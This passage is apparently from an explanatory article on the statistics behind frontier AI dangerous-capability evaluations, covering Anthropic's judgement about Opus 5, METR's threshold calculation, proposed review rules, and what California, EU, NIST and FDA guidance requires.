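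Judgement can take in evidence that significance tests miss, but it can also give weak evidence too much weight. Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, but Anthropic still judged it less capable, partly because of a few attempts to plan a 24-hour protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only attempt. An early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in another. The failures are informative because the transcripts show the model getting stuck endlessly checking its own work. However, one success in one attempt against none in two has a one-sided p-value of 0.33. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't run these experiments at scale, yet it cites them in concluding that Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel biological weapons.

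A numerical threshold also requires judgement. Someone has to choose the baseline for Anthropic's doubling, decide how long it must last and estimate how much of it is due to AI. Zinner reports that METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from private figures behind Anthropic's August risk report. METR thought the company might have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters far less than the uncertainty in either figure.

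It seems best to use both triggers and expert judgement, but to make it easier for experts to add safeguards than to remove them. Experts should be free to act before a trigger is reached, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. If the company wants to ignore a trigger that has been reached, an outside reviewer should see the reasons first. The company should also replace a test before models saturate it, because if it waits, pressure to launch could also affect which replacement it chooses.

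### What rules and reviewers ask for

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi note that laws and voluntary commitments increasingly call for dangerous-capability tests before release. They add that current practice readily shows what a model can do but rarely gives rigorous evidence of what it can't do at the rates that matter for policy.

California and EU rules leave most statistical choices to developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their capability thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for scientifically rigorous, reproducible evaluations. Neither sets a significance level, a minimum power or a sample size for these tests. NIST's statistical guidance explains suitable methods, but developers don't have to follow it. The FDA asks drug companies for more statistical justification,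 as its draft guidance on priors shows.

Independent reviewers currently ask for more than the law requires. In criticising the staff survey, METR effectively asked for larger samples, more precise questions and more careful framing. Its autumn assessment also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where its conclusions depend on private data. For a test of a dangerous skill, a useful report would give the success rate that counts as dangerous, the numbers of trials and successes, the chance that the test would miss a model version with that success rate, and the result that would have changed the decision.
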